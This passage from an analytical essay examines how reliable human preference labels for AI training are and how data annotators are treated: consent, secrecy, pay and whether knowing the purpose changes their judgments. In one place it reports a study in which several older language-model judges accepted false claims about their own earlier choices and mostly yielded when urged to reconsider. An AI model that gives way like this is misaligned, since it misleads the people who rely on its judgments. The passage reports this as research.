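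The filter may also remove careful annotators. Li and colleagues designed PluriHarms so that requests on similar subjects ranged from harmless to appalling, which means a careful annotator's ratings ought to vary within a theme. Someone who gives 5 to a worried parent's question about online grooming and 100 to a groomer's request for advice has more varied ratings than someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions children and strangers, yet the filter would be more likely to keep the second person. This may also partly explain why the steadier half looked stricter.

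Dropping participants who give inconsistent answers can also exclude people with mixed but sincere views. Keswani and colleagues found that participants changed their answers more often when they found a comparison difficult, when they weighed more of the facts, and, to a modest extent, when they took longer to decide. Someone who sees the case for both honesty and discretion might advise telling the friend about the affair one month and advise caution the next. Excluding her would favor people who apply one simple rule. But other participants kept changing which facts they weighed and spent less time on their answers, so some of the instability was probably carelessness. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show why a person changed, and that developers need to collect reasons as well.

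### Explaining choices they did not make

People's stated reasons can also be unreliable, because people don't always know why they chose something. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people on Prolific and had each of them compare 20 pairs of chatbot replies from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. After 10 of these choices, Wu showed the participant's selected reply on a new page and asked for a justification. In four of those 10 cases, the page instead showed the rejected reply, under a heading stating that the participant had selected it. The other reply was no longer visible, so participants had to rely on memory to notice the swap.

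Participants objected in 18 of the 200 cases, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant had chosen a reply that traced Lucifer's title of "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rival reply, which wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". Psychologists call this choice blindness and had earlier found it with photographs of faces and with political opinions.

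The justifications suggest that people noticed more than they reported. In 42 cases the justification drew on the substituted reply, as in the Lucifer example. In 69 it drew on the reply the person had chosen, so they remembered something of their choice. Another 71 were too vague to tell ("Good response. I like it"). Nine people who had raised no objection described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards, which brings the share who noticed something to 40 per cent. Some of them may have assumed that the website had a fault and carried on.

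In the experiment, many people left a false record of their judgment uncorrected, and some defended it seconds or minutes after choosing the opposite. These people probably cared little about the choice, and a justification written afterwards is weak evidence of what they value. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, or that 91 per cent of preference labels are wrong, since annotation platforms don't normally swap people's choices.

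Using language models as judges wouldn't necessarily help. Wu told fifteen models, all now old, that they had preferred the reply they had in fact rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, but the other six accepted it in 4 to 33 per cent of cases. When Wu reported the choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider, the typical model gave way about 91 per cent of the time.

### Item, person or task

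Annotators can disagree for several reasons, most of which have little to do with values. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten people with experience of annotation projects. They argue that annotation is a form of measurement, so it should be reliable, meaning that repeating it gives the same result, and valid, meaning that it captures what it is supposed to capture. Agreement between annotators doesn't establish validity, since they may all have misread an instruction in the same way. Researchers also rarely check whether an annotator gives the same answer when judging the same item again. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported such a check.

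They list five sources of annotation problems, any of which could explain a label for answer B in the affair example:

- Error: the annotator ignored the instructions or clicked the wrong button.
- Ambiguity: the instructions didn't say whether "better" meant kinder or more honest.
- Impossibility: the prompt left out something decisive, such as whether the friend already suspects.
- Subjectivity: the annotator values discretion.
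- Identity: the company wanted a human preference, but the annotator had pasted the question into another chatbot.

When annotators disagree, the disagreement concerns their values only if it comes from subjectivity. Yet Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Withholding pay does not fix an ambiguous instruction, which can also cause disagreement.

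The form of the task greatly affects the preferences people record. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot replies in two ways. In one, they rated each reply separately from 1 to 5, and in the other they chose between the two replies or said that they had no preference. A student's ratings implied the same preference as her direct choice only 60 per cent of the time, though many mismatches involved a tie, so outright reversals were less common. Two different students agreed about as often when choosing directly (59 per cent). The sets of items that provoked strong disagreement in each format overlapped by only about a quarter, so a reply that looks controversial in one format may not in the other.

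In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues found that features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained about 27 per cent of the variation in ratings. Annotators' traits, such as education and politics, explained about 2 per cent, or 7 per cent when combinations of traits were included. The researchers had chosen requests that differed widely in harm, so the comparison was bound to favour the requests. And two people of the same age, education and politics can still hold different values.

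Ratings can depend heavily on the rater's individual outlook. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies about mental health. On whether the chatbot was clear about its limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the replies 2 out of 5. Of the 170 replies that a colleague rated 4, this psychiatrist rated 163 as 2. In an interview, the strict psychiatrist explained that a high rating required the chatbot to say outright that it was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if it didn't claim to be offering therapy and suggested professional help. Both applied a clear standard, but the average of their ratings, about 3, reflects neither standard.

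### When noisy labels are still useful

A developer can reply, often rightly, that individual labels needn't be reliable because a reward model learns from thousands of them. Suppose 100 people compare the two answers about the affair. Sixty have a view, and they split 36 to 24 in favour of A. The other 40 choose at random, adding about 20 to each side and making the total about 56 to 44. The gap between the scores shrinks from 0.41 to 0.24, but A still scores higher, and with enough labels the developer can be confident that it does.

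Now suppose B is longer, and people without a view pick the longer answer 70 per cent of the time. They add 12 votes to A and 28 to B, so B wins 52 to 48. Collecting another ten thousand labels the same way would only make the developer more confident in the wrong result.

The pairs of equivalent requests in PluriHarms include an example of each situation. One pair asked how to reverse-engineer an app to find its weaknesses. About 22 per cent of annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, but they erred in both directions, and the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3. For the reactor pair, the share was similar, at 24 per cent, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. If the two reactor requests really are equivalent, the wording shifted ratings in one direction, and hiring more annotators wouldn't remove the 15-point difference.

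The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. Wu trained small reward models on Anthropic's data after reversing some of the labels. Reversing a random 10 per cent lowered one model's accuracy by less than a percentage point. Reversing a random 30 per cent changed which answer this model preferred in 20 per cent of test pairs, but reversing the 30 per cent that were the closest calls changed it in 40 per cent. This last test is harsher than anything likely in practice, since a real bias wouldn't reverse every close call, and larger models may be less affected. But people's preferences are weakest in close calls, so these are the labels that an answer's length or wording is most likely to decide.

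Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of the developer's reply. They say that someone who chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. They want developers to check for the other cases by asking annotators some questions twice. They estimate this would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They haven't tested whether acting on the results produces a better reward model.

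### Agreeing to rate is not agreeing to be represented

A person can freely agree to rate a thousand chatbot replies and still have good reason to object if the company presents her ratings as her moral views. Whoever gave "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 had agreed to score replies, and may not have thought about it beyond that. This hardly matters if annotators are only applying the company's policy, but it matters if the company treats the ratings as evidence of what people value, or tells the public that ordinary people's values shaped its chatbot.

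An annotator's consent covers that use only if she knows in advance that the company will read her choices as moral views, and can say when a particular choice doesn't express one. The PluriHarms participants had some notice, since their instructions told them to rely on their own values. An annotator who is asked only which reply is better has no such notice. If the only options are A and B, the company also gets a label from people who would rather not take a position. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering "unsure" or "cannot judge" as an answer and not penalising people who use it.

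A company that promises contributors their values will count also has to tell them about the filters it applies to their answers. Otherwise someone who gave sincere but changeable answers may believe she had a say even though the company discarded her answers.

Even a settled view can change, and at most an annotator agreed that her label would stand for what she thought on the day.

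## What do paid annotators know about the purpose of their work?

*You Could Be Next* is a 2026 report for The Verge and New York Magazine, for which the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers. One of them, Katya, enjoyed her first project at the data vendor Mercor, but her managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told her whose AI she was training or what the project was for.

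Some annotators know that they are training an AI system. *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (Horgan, 2026) quotes a recruiting email for Mercor that offers work for "the research teams behind leading AI models", such as writing prompts and grading answers. Horgan could tell from the email what he would be doing and what sort of company wanted it, but not which company, or whether his grades would train a general chatbot, a tutor for schoolchildren or something he would object to.

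### Where the information gets lost

Large developers buy much of this work from vendors. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's investigation for the Dutch research group SOMO, found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 of them. Developers rarely name their vendors, so Silva compiled the list from public sources, and the real number is probably higher.

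Vendors also subcontract. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 report by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the advocacy group TechEquity, gives an example. GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Hitachi, supplies Google with people who rate its AI models. It employs some of them itself and gets others from at least seven staffing firms, so a rater may be paid by one company, take instructions from a second and improve the product of a third.

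These raters nevertheless knew that they were working on Google products. Kirn Gill II, who rates search results for the vendor Telus, also knew, and he could explain that Google runs the same search through two versions of its algorithm and asks him which results serve the user better. A long chain of companies therefore doesn't keep annotators ignorant unless someone in the chain decides not to tell them.

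Workers at Mercor know projects by code names. Dias (2026) spent a year mapping older platforms and describes the same practice there in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*. Advertisements often gave a nickname or a short description but didn't name the client. A project on Telus called "Spoofy Doo" paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos that looked like security-camera footage, and Dias couldn't find out who wanted the videos.

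Splitting the work into small parts makes its purpose even harder to see. In the projects Dzieza describes, one person writes the criteria for a good answer, another grades the criteria, and others use them to judge a chatbot. Some teams of professionals spend days inventing the emails, minutes and forecasts of an imaginary company, which another team then uses to set problems that a model can't solve. The teams had names like "Management Consulting World No. 133", and their members could only guess how many other teams there were.

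Even someone who thinks hard about a task may not be able to work out what it is for. Ernest, a former online tutor, listened to recorded conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marked to the millisecond when each person started and stopped talking. He guessed he was helping an AI converse more naturally. That is a sensible guess, but the same timestamps could help a company transcribe its customers' calls or a government transcribe intercepted calls.

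Dias gives a case in which the hidden use was military. In February 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism revealed that gig workers in Africa had unknowingly helped a secret US military unit called Big Safari, whose suppliers included the vendor Appen. A former Appen worker told the Bureau that "they were secretive about the ultimate goal".

Annotators also have little time to ask questions. Katya received the email offering her second project on a Sunday evening and had 45 minutes to sign a contract and join an induction call. When a project ends as suddenly as her first one did, annotators don't learn whether the developer used their judgments.

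### What annotators may tell each other

Workers' contracts make it risky for them to pool what they know. Dzieza reports that people on these projects who find out who the client is are not allowed to tell anyone, including their colleagues. One Mercor agreement allows them to say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Some workers are so afraid of being fired that they replace project code names with their own on public forums, calling a project named Raven "Poe", for example.

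Appen's terms prohibit workers from using groups or chats outside its own channels "to discuss confidential information". Workers set up such groups anyway, where they help one another understand the tasks. Dias could investigate the work only because she joined these groups.

These agreements can also make it harder to get help. The German political foundation FES describes a woman who reviewed graphic material every day and whose agreement barred her from explaining her job to her psychotherapist. She told him or her that she worked for a call centre, and the counselling did little good. A court might well refuse to enforce such a term, but someone who fears losing her job is unlikely to challenge it.

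### How annotators describe their contribution

The annotators in *Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) had a clearer idea of the product than Katya did. The researchers, who worked at Google, interviewed 25 annotators in India in 2020 and 2021. Most of the annotators marked objects such as pedestrians and traffic lights in images for self-driving cars. Their employers had emphasized the connection with AI when hiring them. One recruiter asked a candidate which self-driving cars he liked, and companies commonly tested candidates' programming skills, though none of these annotators needed them for the job.

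After starting work, annotators heard much less about AI. Training usually took two weeks and covered the software and the steps of each task. When a project was short of time, some companies skipped the training, and newcomers learned by watching the person next to them.

Many were still proud of the work. "Without data they don't work," one said of AI systems. Another said that a car trained on wrong labels would make wrong predictions. But they had little say over which labels counted as correct. A client rejected one annotator's work because he hadn't separated dry grass from gravel, although the original instructions didn't mention that distinction. He replied that it made no difference where there was a fence, since the car would keep its distance from the fence. The company attributed this to laziness. A colleague in the same study said that a label that followed the rules might not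 be correct, because the client set the criteria "up to their liking". Coyne would call her role extension, because she knew she was applying the client's judgment.

More recent accounts of the work are often gloomier. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Of those surveyed, 52 per cent believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36 per cent thought it would replace their own. Seventy-four per cent were concerned that AI helps spread disinformation, and 54 per cent about surveillance.

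These percentages describe the people who answered and can't reliably be extended to annotators in general. The organisers tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks. They wrote in the introduction to the questionnaire, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that the results would support organisations "working to build worker power". People with a grievance were probably more likely to reply than contented people, although some with serious grievances may have stayed away for fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement. Even with a random sample of 160, the 52 per cent figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The respondents also included content moderators and technical writers, whose work may have little to do with comparing a chatbot's answers.

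The survey measured beliefs, too, and someone can believe she is training her replacement without a manager telling her so. She can also worry about disinformation without thinking that her own ratings contribute to it. Many people who have never rated a chatbot share that worry, and the survey had no comparison group.

The Data Workers' Inquiry collects longer accounts that workers research themselves. According to Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, in *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, 25 data workers from ten countries took part between 2023 and 2025 and produced 21 reports, comics, films and other pieces. Participants had to have some involvement in organising workers, partly because this left them better placed to handle the risks of speaking out. The project therefore can't show how common a complaint is, but it can show that a problem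 exists and how it feels to the people affected. The project's website includes Roukaya al-Hammada's report on Syrian refugees in Lebanon, titled "If I Had Another Job, I Would Not Accept Data Annotation Tasks", and a piece by James Mojez Oyange about consent to supplying pictures of one's own body as training data.

Mercor's professionals also often talk about AI replacing workers. Katie Williams, a video editor who captions and rates clips, told the Wall Street Journal that she jokes with friends about "training AI to take my job someday", according to Futurism. Katya had lost her work to ChatGPT and disliked the idea of teaching a model to do it. An analyst at Mercor who answered the union's survey was training a model to choose whom to hire, and felt this was helping to get rid of recruiters. All three could see what the work might do to a profession, whether or not they knew who the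 client was.

Neither Wang and colleagues nor AWU-CWA and TechEquity report asking annotators whether they saw themselves as shaping an AI's values. The moral worries that workers raised unprompted were mostly about uses of the finished system. One person who had labelled satellite images wanted to see the end product "and know it's not something horrible". A worker on the platform Outlier regretted that the work would serve warfare and the police. A rater who used to be an advocate for crime victims signed up for the most disturbing tasks because "someone has to train the bot" and she could cope with the material. She didn't mention any influence over what the bot would consider right.

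This fits the suspicion that choosing between two answers doesn't feel like giving a moral opinion, but it is weak evidence because people seldom mention things they weren't asked about.

### Why some workers get a warning and others don't

Task designers write the descriptions that annotators read before accepting a task. In *Locating Risk*, Zhang, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities, about how they decided whether to warn annotators of distressing content. All of them had used crowdsourcing sites to post tasks involving hate speech, violence or other distressing material.

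Task designers had no common standard for warning workers about upsetting material. Some named the kind of material and the feelings it might provoke, such as fear. One only added keywords like "toxicity" to the listing. Another thought an accurate description of the task was enough warning. Designers also guessed how much workers could tolerate. One assumed that they were used to such material and were "not getting new revelations about how the internet works", while another reviewed the material with colleagues to agree on a limit.

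Several designers kept warnings vague because they feared biased labels. If workers know a study is about prejudice in job advertisements, they may look for prejudice and find it everywhere. One designer suggested telling workers they would be giving opinions about a computer system. Designers also worried that screening and warning workers would shrink the pool and slow the project.

The worry about priming is reasonable when a warning reveals the answer the researchers expect, but much less convincing when the warning is only that some texts contain racial slurs, which workers will discover within minutes anyway.

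Losing certain people from the pool is a harder problem. Someone who has suffered racist abuse may decline a task full of it, but may also be best able to recognise an insult that others miss. One designer avoided the platform's screening tools so as not to exclude marginalised people. But if a designer leaves out the warning to keep such people in the pool, those most likely to be hurt will see the material without having chosen to.

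Other designers thought that warnings improved the data. One noticed that people who hadn't been properly warned gave more short, vague answers, perhaps because they wanted to get away from the subject. Others said that treating people well gives a designer a good reputation on workers' forums, which attracts more careful workers. Zhang and colleagues didn't compare labels made with and without warnings, so both sides are relying on impressions. An experiment that informed some annotators and not others could settle the matter.

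Designers faced little risk if they said nothing. One said that his company had guidelines on warning people but that "there would be no consequences" for ignoring them. Another copied a supervisor's template, including its warning, without changes. At one company a separate department checked every task before it went out, but this seems to have been unusual. The university researchers had to submit their work to ethics boards, but all of them said the boards had exempted it from the stricter rules for research on people.

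Designers often learned about harm only from complaints. A worker told one designer that the content had given him post-traumatic stress disorder. Another designer had stopped collecting feedback because he thought people exaggerated when invited to complain. On one platform, people who left a task early never saw the feedback form, so the designer heard least from those who found the work unbearable.

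Leaving a task early can also cost workers money. One designer told workers they could stop at any time without harming their standing, but those who stopped lost their pay for the task. Someone who comes across a description of child abuse 40 minutes into an hour-long task must then either finish or go unpaid for those 40 minutes. Paying workers for the part they completed would remove that pressure, and some designers mentioned platform tools that allow this.

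### Agreeing when refusal costs income

In the union's survey, 70 per cent of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. Most said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11 per cent said they would lose their job if they didn't sign. It is unclear from the report whether this is 11 per cent of all respondents or only of those who were given a form, so the number could be between about 12 and 18 people. A signature from one of these workers shows that they had at least seen the form, but it hardly shows that they agreed willingly.

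Refusing a task can also reduce a worker's income, even when nobody threatens dismissal. One Telus worker thought opting out might leave her with no tasks. The typical respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, and a quarter of respondents relied on public assistance such as food aid. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, mostly without pay.

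A person's consent can still count when she needs the money. Almost everyone who works needs the money, and a rule that poor people can't consent to paid work would only take options away from them. It seems to matter more whether the employer would make her worse off for refusing. An employer that tells a rater to sign or leave is threatening to take away a job she already has. An offer to someone out of work usually gives her an extra option, and she is no worse off if she turns it down.

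Katya was short of money and urgently needed a new home, so she signed at once when Mercor offered her work that required a background check and monitoring software. Refusing would have left her in the same position, but she was in that position because she had lost her previous work to ChatGPT, and its maker, OpenAI, has been a client of Mercor's. She never learned whose model she was training, so she couldn't know whether she was working for the company whose product had replaced her.

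The terms may also get worse after someone has accepted them. Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed about Mercor said that as projects went on, the demands grew, the time allowed shrank and the pay fell. Katya later worked on a project that was similar to her first but harder, and it paid $8 an hour less. Chris, a screenwriter with no other income, began switching off the monitoring software while he read instructions so that he would look faster, which meant he wasn't paid for that time. By then, leaving would have meant giving up a job he had organised his days around.

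Pressure of this kind also affects the judgments. A retail expert wrote problems for a model, and when the time limit for each one fell from eight hours to three and a half, she started asking chatbots to write them, against the rules. Dias found that Brazilians who checked posts for Meta through Appen, and had to judge 40 an hour to earn $3.50, often turned to ChatGPT. In both cases, the developer was paying for a person's judgment but sometimes got another model's. The developer would have trouble finding this out, because a worker who admitted it could lose the job.

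Some people have good reasons to want this work and would lose out if developers stopped offering it. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) mentions rates of $150 an hour or more, and a Longreads excerpt from Dzieza's report mentions a playwright who makes $10,000 a month. Dzieza adds that even people who do well know that each job lasts only until a machine can do what they are demonstrating.

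Others do the work mainly because they can do it at home. In the union's survey, 34 per cent of respondents said they had a disability. One worker had caught COVID three times at an earlier job on a campus, with worse symptoms each time, and went back to working online. Another had become good at judging a chatbot's accuracy and tone, and enjoyed it until her employer changed her tasks without warning. Many respondents wanted to stay if the pay and conditions improved.

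So economic pressure doesn't show that annotators would prefer not to do the work, but it does make information about the work more valuable to them. A lawyer also works for money, but she knows who her client is and can turn down a case she finds repugnant. An annotator who knew as much might still accept nearly every job. But the Outlier worker who objected to warfare could then refuse only the projects he objects to, instead of having to choose between all the work and none.

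### What secrecy protects

Developers have commercial reasons for secrecy. A list of the questions a company is paying lawyers to write would show a rival what the company's model can't yet do. When Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of the vendor Scale AI in June 2025, Google quickly announced that it would stop using Scale, reportedly to keep Meta from learning about its strategy and data. Google had reportedly accounted for about a fifth of Scale's revenue, and a month after the deal Scale announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors. A vendor that let its clients' plans leak could expect to lose those clients too.

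Confidentiality can protect other people as well. Katya read conversations between a chatbot and real users, who would probably not want her to repeat them. People who look for ways to make a model misbehave shouldn't publish the ones that work. When Amazon screens vendors for its cloud marketplace, it checks their cybersecurity and whether their employees sign confidentiality agreements. Silva found no sign that Amazon also checks how they treat those employees.

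Hiding the client's name could also help keep ratings fair, because an annotator who likes Google might favour an answer she knows is from Google's model. But the vendor can prevent this by not labelling the answers, and still tell her which company commissioned the comparison.

Most of these reasons support forbidding annotators to pass on what they learn, but not leaving them without any idea of what their work is for. The best argument for telling them less is that a company can't count on 30,000 contractors to keep a secret when many of them will be gone within weeks. That is a good reason to withhold the client's name and the details of an unreleased product, but a poor reason to withhold the general purpose of the work. Mercor's agreement lets workers tell outsiders that they are helping a leading AI lab improve its models, so some description is evidently safe.

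Milagros Miceli, the sociologist who leads the work on the Data Workers' Inquiry's method, told Dias that all workers should know whom they work for and how much profit their work generates. The client's name matters for some decisions, because a person may be happy to improve a chatbot but not one of Meta's. For many others, a description without the name would be enough. It could give the kind of product, the uses the client has ruled out, whether the client may reuse the judgments elsewhere, and whether annotators should apply the company's policy or their own values. Appen could have told its workers in Africa that a project was for a military customer without mentioning Big Safari.

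## Do annotators judge differently when they understand more?

If a vendor told annotators what their work was for, their consent would be better informed, but their labels might change. An annotator who learns that a chatbot is for schoolchildren may pick the gentler of two replies, even if she prefers the blunter one herself. The task designers in Zhang and colleagues' study kept their warnings vague partly because of this worry. If they are right, a developer has to accept either less informed consent or lower-quality data.

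The conflict is more or less serious depending on what the developer explains. The developer can tell annotators about the task (what to judge and by what standard), the system (what the AI can do and how it learns) or the purpose (what product the judgments will shape, and for whom). Researchers have run randomised experiments on what annotators see during a task and what they believe about a system. They have also tested telling people the purpose, but in a bargaining game. None of these experiments varied what people were told about the purpose while they compared a chatbot's replies.

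### Beliefs about what the system can do

Suppose a self-driving car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. An annotator who assumes the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road, and training will teach the car to take it. If the trained car still swerves now and then, it will go over the edge. The annotator knew what she valued, but she overestimated how well the car would drive.

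*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to argue that people's preferences depend partly on what they think an AI can do. In a simpler case, a safe action earns 0 points, while a risky one leads to a second move that wins or loses 10. An annotator who thinks the AI will get the second move right 80 per cent of the time values the risky action at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points and prefers it. If the AI actually gets it right 40 per cent of the time, the risky action is worth −2 points, and her label trains the AI to choose the worse action.

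Dandekar and colleagues predict choices with a formula that has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, but they score each action by what the annotator expects this particular AI to do next. One older approach scores a clip of behaviour by the rewards earned in it, and another scores each action on the assumption that the AI will behave perfectly afterwards.

In this analysis, the ideal belief is the one whose labels would produce the best trained system from a given set of comparisons. If an annotator's estimate of an action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the system's expected total reward falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. With γ at 0.9, an error of 1 point can lower expected total reward by up to 10 points. The proof assumes that annotators always choose in line with their beliefs and that the system obeys every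 label, so the result can't be used to calculate the loss for a real chatbot.

The researchers also simulated annotators who judged routes across a small grid with dangerous squares. The simulated agent sometimes moved at random, and the annotators had different beliefs about how often. Accurate beliefs gave the best results at three of the four levels of randomness. But when the agent moved at random 10 per cent of the time, annotators who wrongly believed it never did so got a higher average return (3.11) than those who knew the truth (1.47).

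Finally, they ran an experiment with people on Prolific, who compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated car. In one pair, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one video and stayed behind it in the other. All the driving was legal, but the faster option was riskier if the car made a mistake. Before making the comparisons, one randomly chosen group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched nothing.

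People who had seen the crash leaned more towards caution than people who had seen the good driving. If the videos had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 1.5 per cent of the time. The effect was still small. If you picked one person at random from each of these groups, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious 31 percentage points more often than less cautious. Neither group differed reliably from people who had watched nothing.

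The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, mostly because many failed attention checks, and it counted only answers given with extreme confidence. If the crash made some people less sure of themselves, the confidence filter could have distorted the comparison. The crash may also have made people more cautious in general, although their written comments suggest they did think less of the car's abilities.

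All three groups read that their answers would help to improve a self-driving car, so the experiment varied beliefs about the system but not about the purpose. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling annotators about a system's known limits, such as an unusually wide turning circle, and showing them recent examples of its behaviour during training, which would also let them see how their choices were affecting it. Their experiment didn't test either recommendation, because its videos were designed to push beliefs up or down rather than make them accurate. If Dandekar and colleagues are right, a developer that explains its system gets better labels as well as better consent.

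### Suggestions on the screen

What annotators see during the task can have a much larger effect, especially when it includes a possible answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 annotators tag excerpts from community conversations. In the main part of the experiment, the excerpts came from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19 and vaccination, and the tags named themes such as mistrust or not wanting to catch the virus. Some annotators saw tags suggested by GPT-4, an old OpenAI model, and others worked without help.

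Five annotators tagged each excerpt. Without help, a majority chose 40 per cent of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. When they saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81 and 87 per cent, depending on how the page presented them. Annotators weren't faster, but they felt more confident. The tag for basing decisions on data went from 4 of the 200 excerpts to 19 in one version, so someone using the labels to learn why New Yorkers got vaccinated would have reached a different conclusion.

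One group saw the heading "Suggested tags from AI" instead of "Suggested tags", and its agreement with GPT-4 was in the same high range. Knowing that the suggestions came from AI evidently didn't stop people from following them.

Some annotators may have followed a suggestion because it pointed out something they had missed. But the suggestions' influence is a problem if a developer uses the labels to test the same model. When Schroeder and colleagues graded GPT-4 against labels that its own suggestions had influenced, its average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, even though its suggestions had not changed. F1 penalises both missing and wrongly added tags and has a maximum of 1.

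A suggested tag is a ready-made answer, so it probably influences people far more than a sentence about the purpose would. Still, the experiment weakens the argument that developers should tell annotators little to keep their labels free of influence. A developer already affects labels through its instructions, the form of the question and everything else on the page.

### Reflecting on one's own background

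Annotators may also judge differently when they think about why they judge as they do. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 people on Prolific to rate the fairness of a job advert for a secretary and an advert for luxury beauty products. Participants first listed their ethnicity, gender and ability and noted how these had affected their lives. After rating the texts, they reread them, highlighted passages that seemed fair or unfair, and explained which parts of their background had shaped each impression. The exercise took 32 minutes on average, far longer than two ordinary ratings would.

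One woman first rated the job advert "very fair", but on reflection she noticed that it asked for native English speakers, which could exclude bilingual people whose English was perfect. The explanations also showed differences that could not be seen from the ratings alone. When the beauty advert promised readers flawless skin, one participant said this made her feel good because she was unhappy with her own, while another felt the advert was telling her she wasn't pretty enough.

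The study had no comparison group, so the woman may have changed her mind simply because she read the advert twice. The researchers also wrote the texts to raise questions of fairness, and people who have to look for the influence of their identity will probably find some. The tags did not always match the explanations. The same woman wrote that the beauty advert could make people on low incomes feel excluded, but she chose only the gender tag.

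Several of the five participants who later gave interviews had found the exercise uncomfortable. One felt guilty about the advantages of being white. Another said that remembering his childhood could be "a little bit emotional", though he was comfortable typing in the details anonymously. A third disliked sharing intimate information until she was assured that Prolific wouldn't pass it on. Her worry was reasonable, since details that seem harmless separately can identify a person when combined.

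Others wrote very little. One man's entire explanation was "Women". Arzberger and colleagues interpret such answers as a choice to withdraw effort, perhaps because the questions were too personal or because crowd work rewards speed. Such a choice is hard to distinguish from carelessness.

Helping annotators to understand their own judgments can mean collecting much more information about them. Someone who agreed to rate two adverts hasn't agreed to describe her childhood or health. A "prefer not to say" button that didn't reduce her pay would let her refuse openly, and the developer would no longer have to guess whether a one-word answer was a refusal.

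### Knowing that an AI will learn

The best evidence about purpose comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had people respond to 24 offers of a share of $10. The researchers told 110 randomly chosen participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and told the other 103 nothing about training.

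The first group rejected more offers of $3 or less, but the two groups responded alike to offers of $4 or more. Participants received 5 per cent of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 could cost them only 15 cents. In a second experiment, people also rejected unfair offers more often even when only strangers would face the AI, which makes self-interest a less likely explanation.

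In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) reversed the AI's role so that it would learn to respond to offers. Participants who expected to make offers to it later could have profited by teaching it to accept unfair ones. They rejected unfair offers anyway, which suggests they were following a sense of fairness rather than planning for later profit.

Participants might also have wanted to look good. In the 2023 experiments, a picture of a webcam kept reminding them that the AI was learning from them. But the effect persisted when the researchers removed the picture, according to the magazine Government Technology. Participants also played the same way when they came back two or three days later. The researchers had told them that they were no longer training an AI, so at least part of this later behaviour was probably habit.

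The most relevant study for consent is *Opting In?* by Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), which let some participants choose whether to train an AI and whether to read how it would use their data. Most agreed to train the AI, but most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected unfair offers more often. In a second experiment, people spent about as long on a detailed notice as on a brief one, and the two notices changed their behaviour by about the same amount.

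The readers chose to read, so they may have cared more about fairness from the start. Even so, the result is a problem for a developer that hopes a long notice will satisfy both consent and data quality. If few annotators read it, the group's judgments will stay mostly the same, but their consent won't mean much.

### When a different judgment is a better one

A change in people's choices isn't necessarily a bias. Someone may accept $2 because it is better than nothing, without thinking that an AI should offer people $2. A developer that wants to predict which offers people will accept should prefer the choices of people who aren't thinking about training an AI. If it wants to know how people think an AI should treat others, the informed choices are better evidence.

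The same reasoning applies to the roles that Coyne distinguishes. An annotator who applies company policy should give much the same labels whatever their purpose. If the purpose changes her labels, the policy probably left too much to her judgment. The case is harder when a developer wants evidence of a community's everyday reactions, because people who are thinking about a future AI may no longer react as they usually do.

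People who know the purpose of their judgments can also use them to pursue their own aims. In 2016, after Twitter users discovered that Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from conversations, they deliberately taught it racist and sexist language. Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Paid annotators are easier to check, but an annotator who thinks a system threatens her profession might be tempted to sabotage the system.

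### A test with chatbot replies

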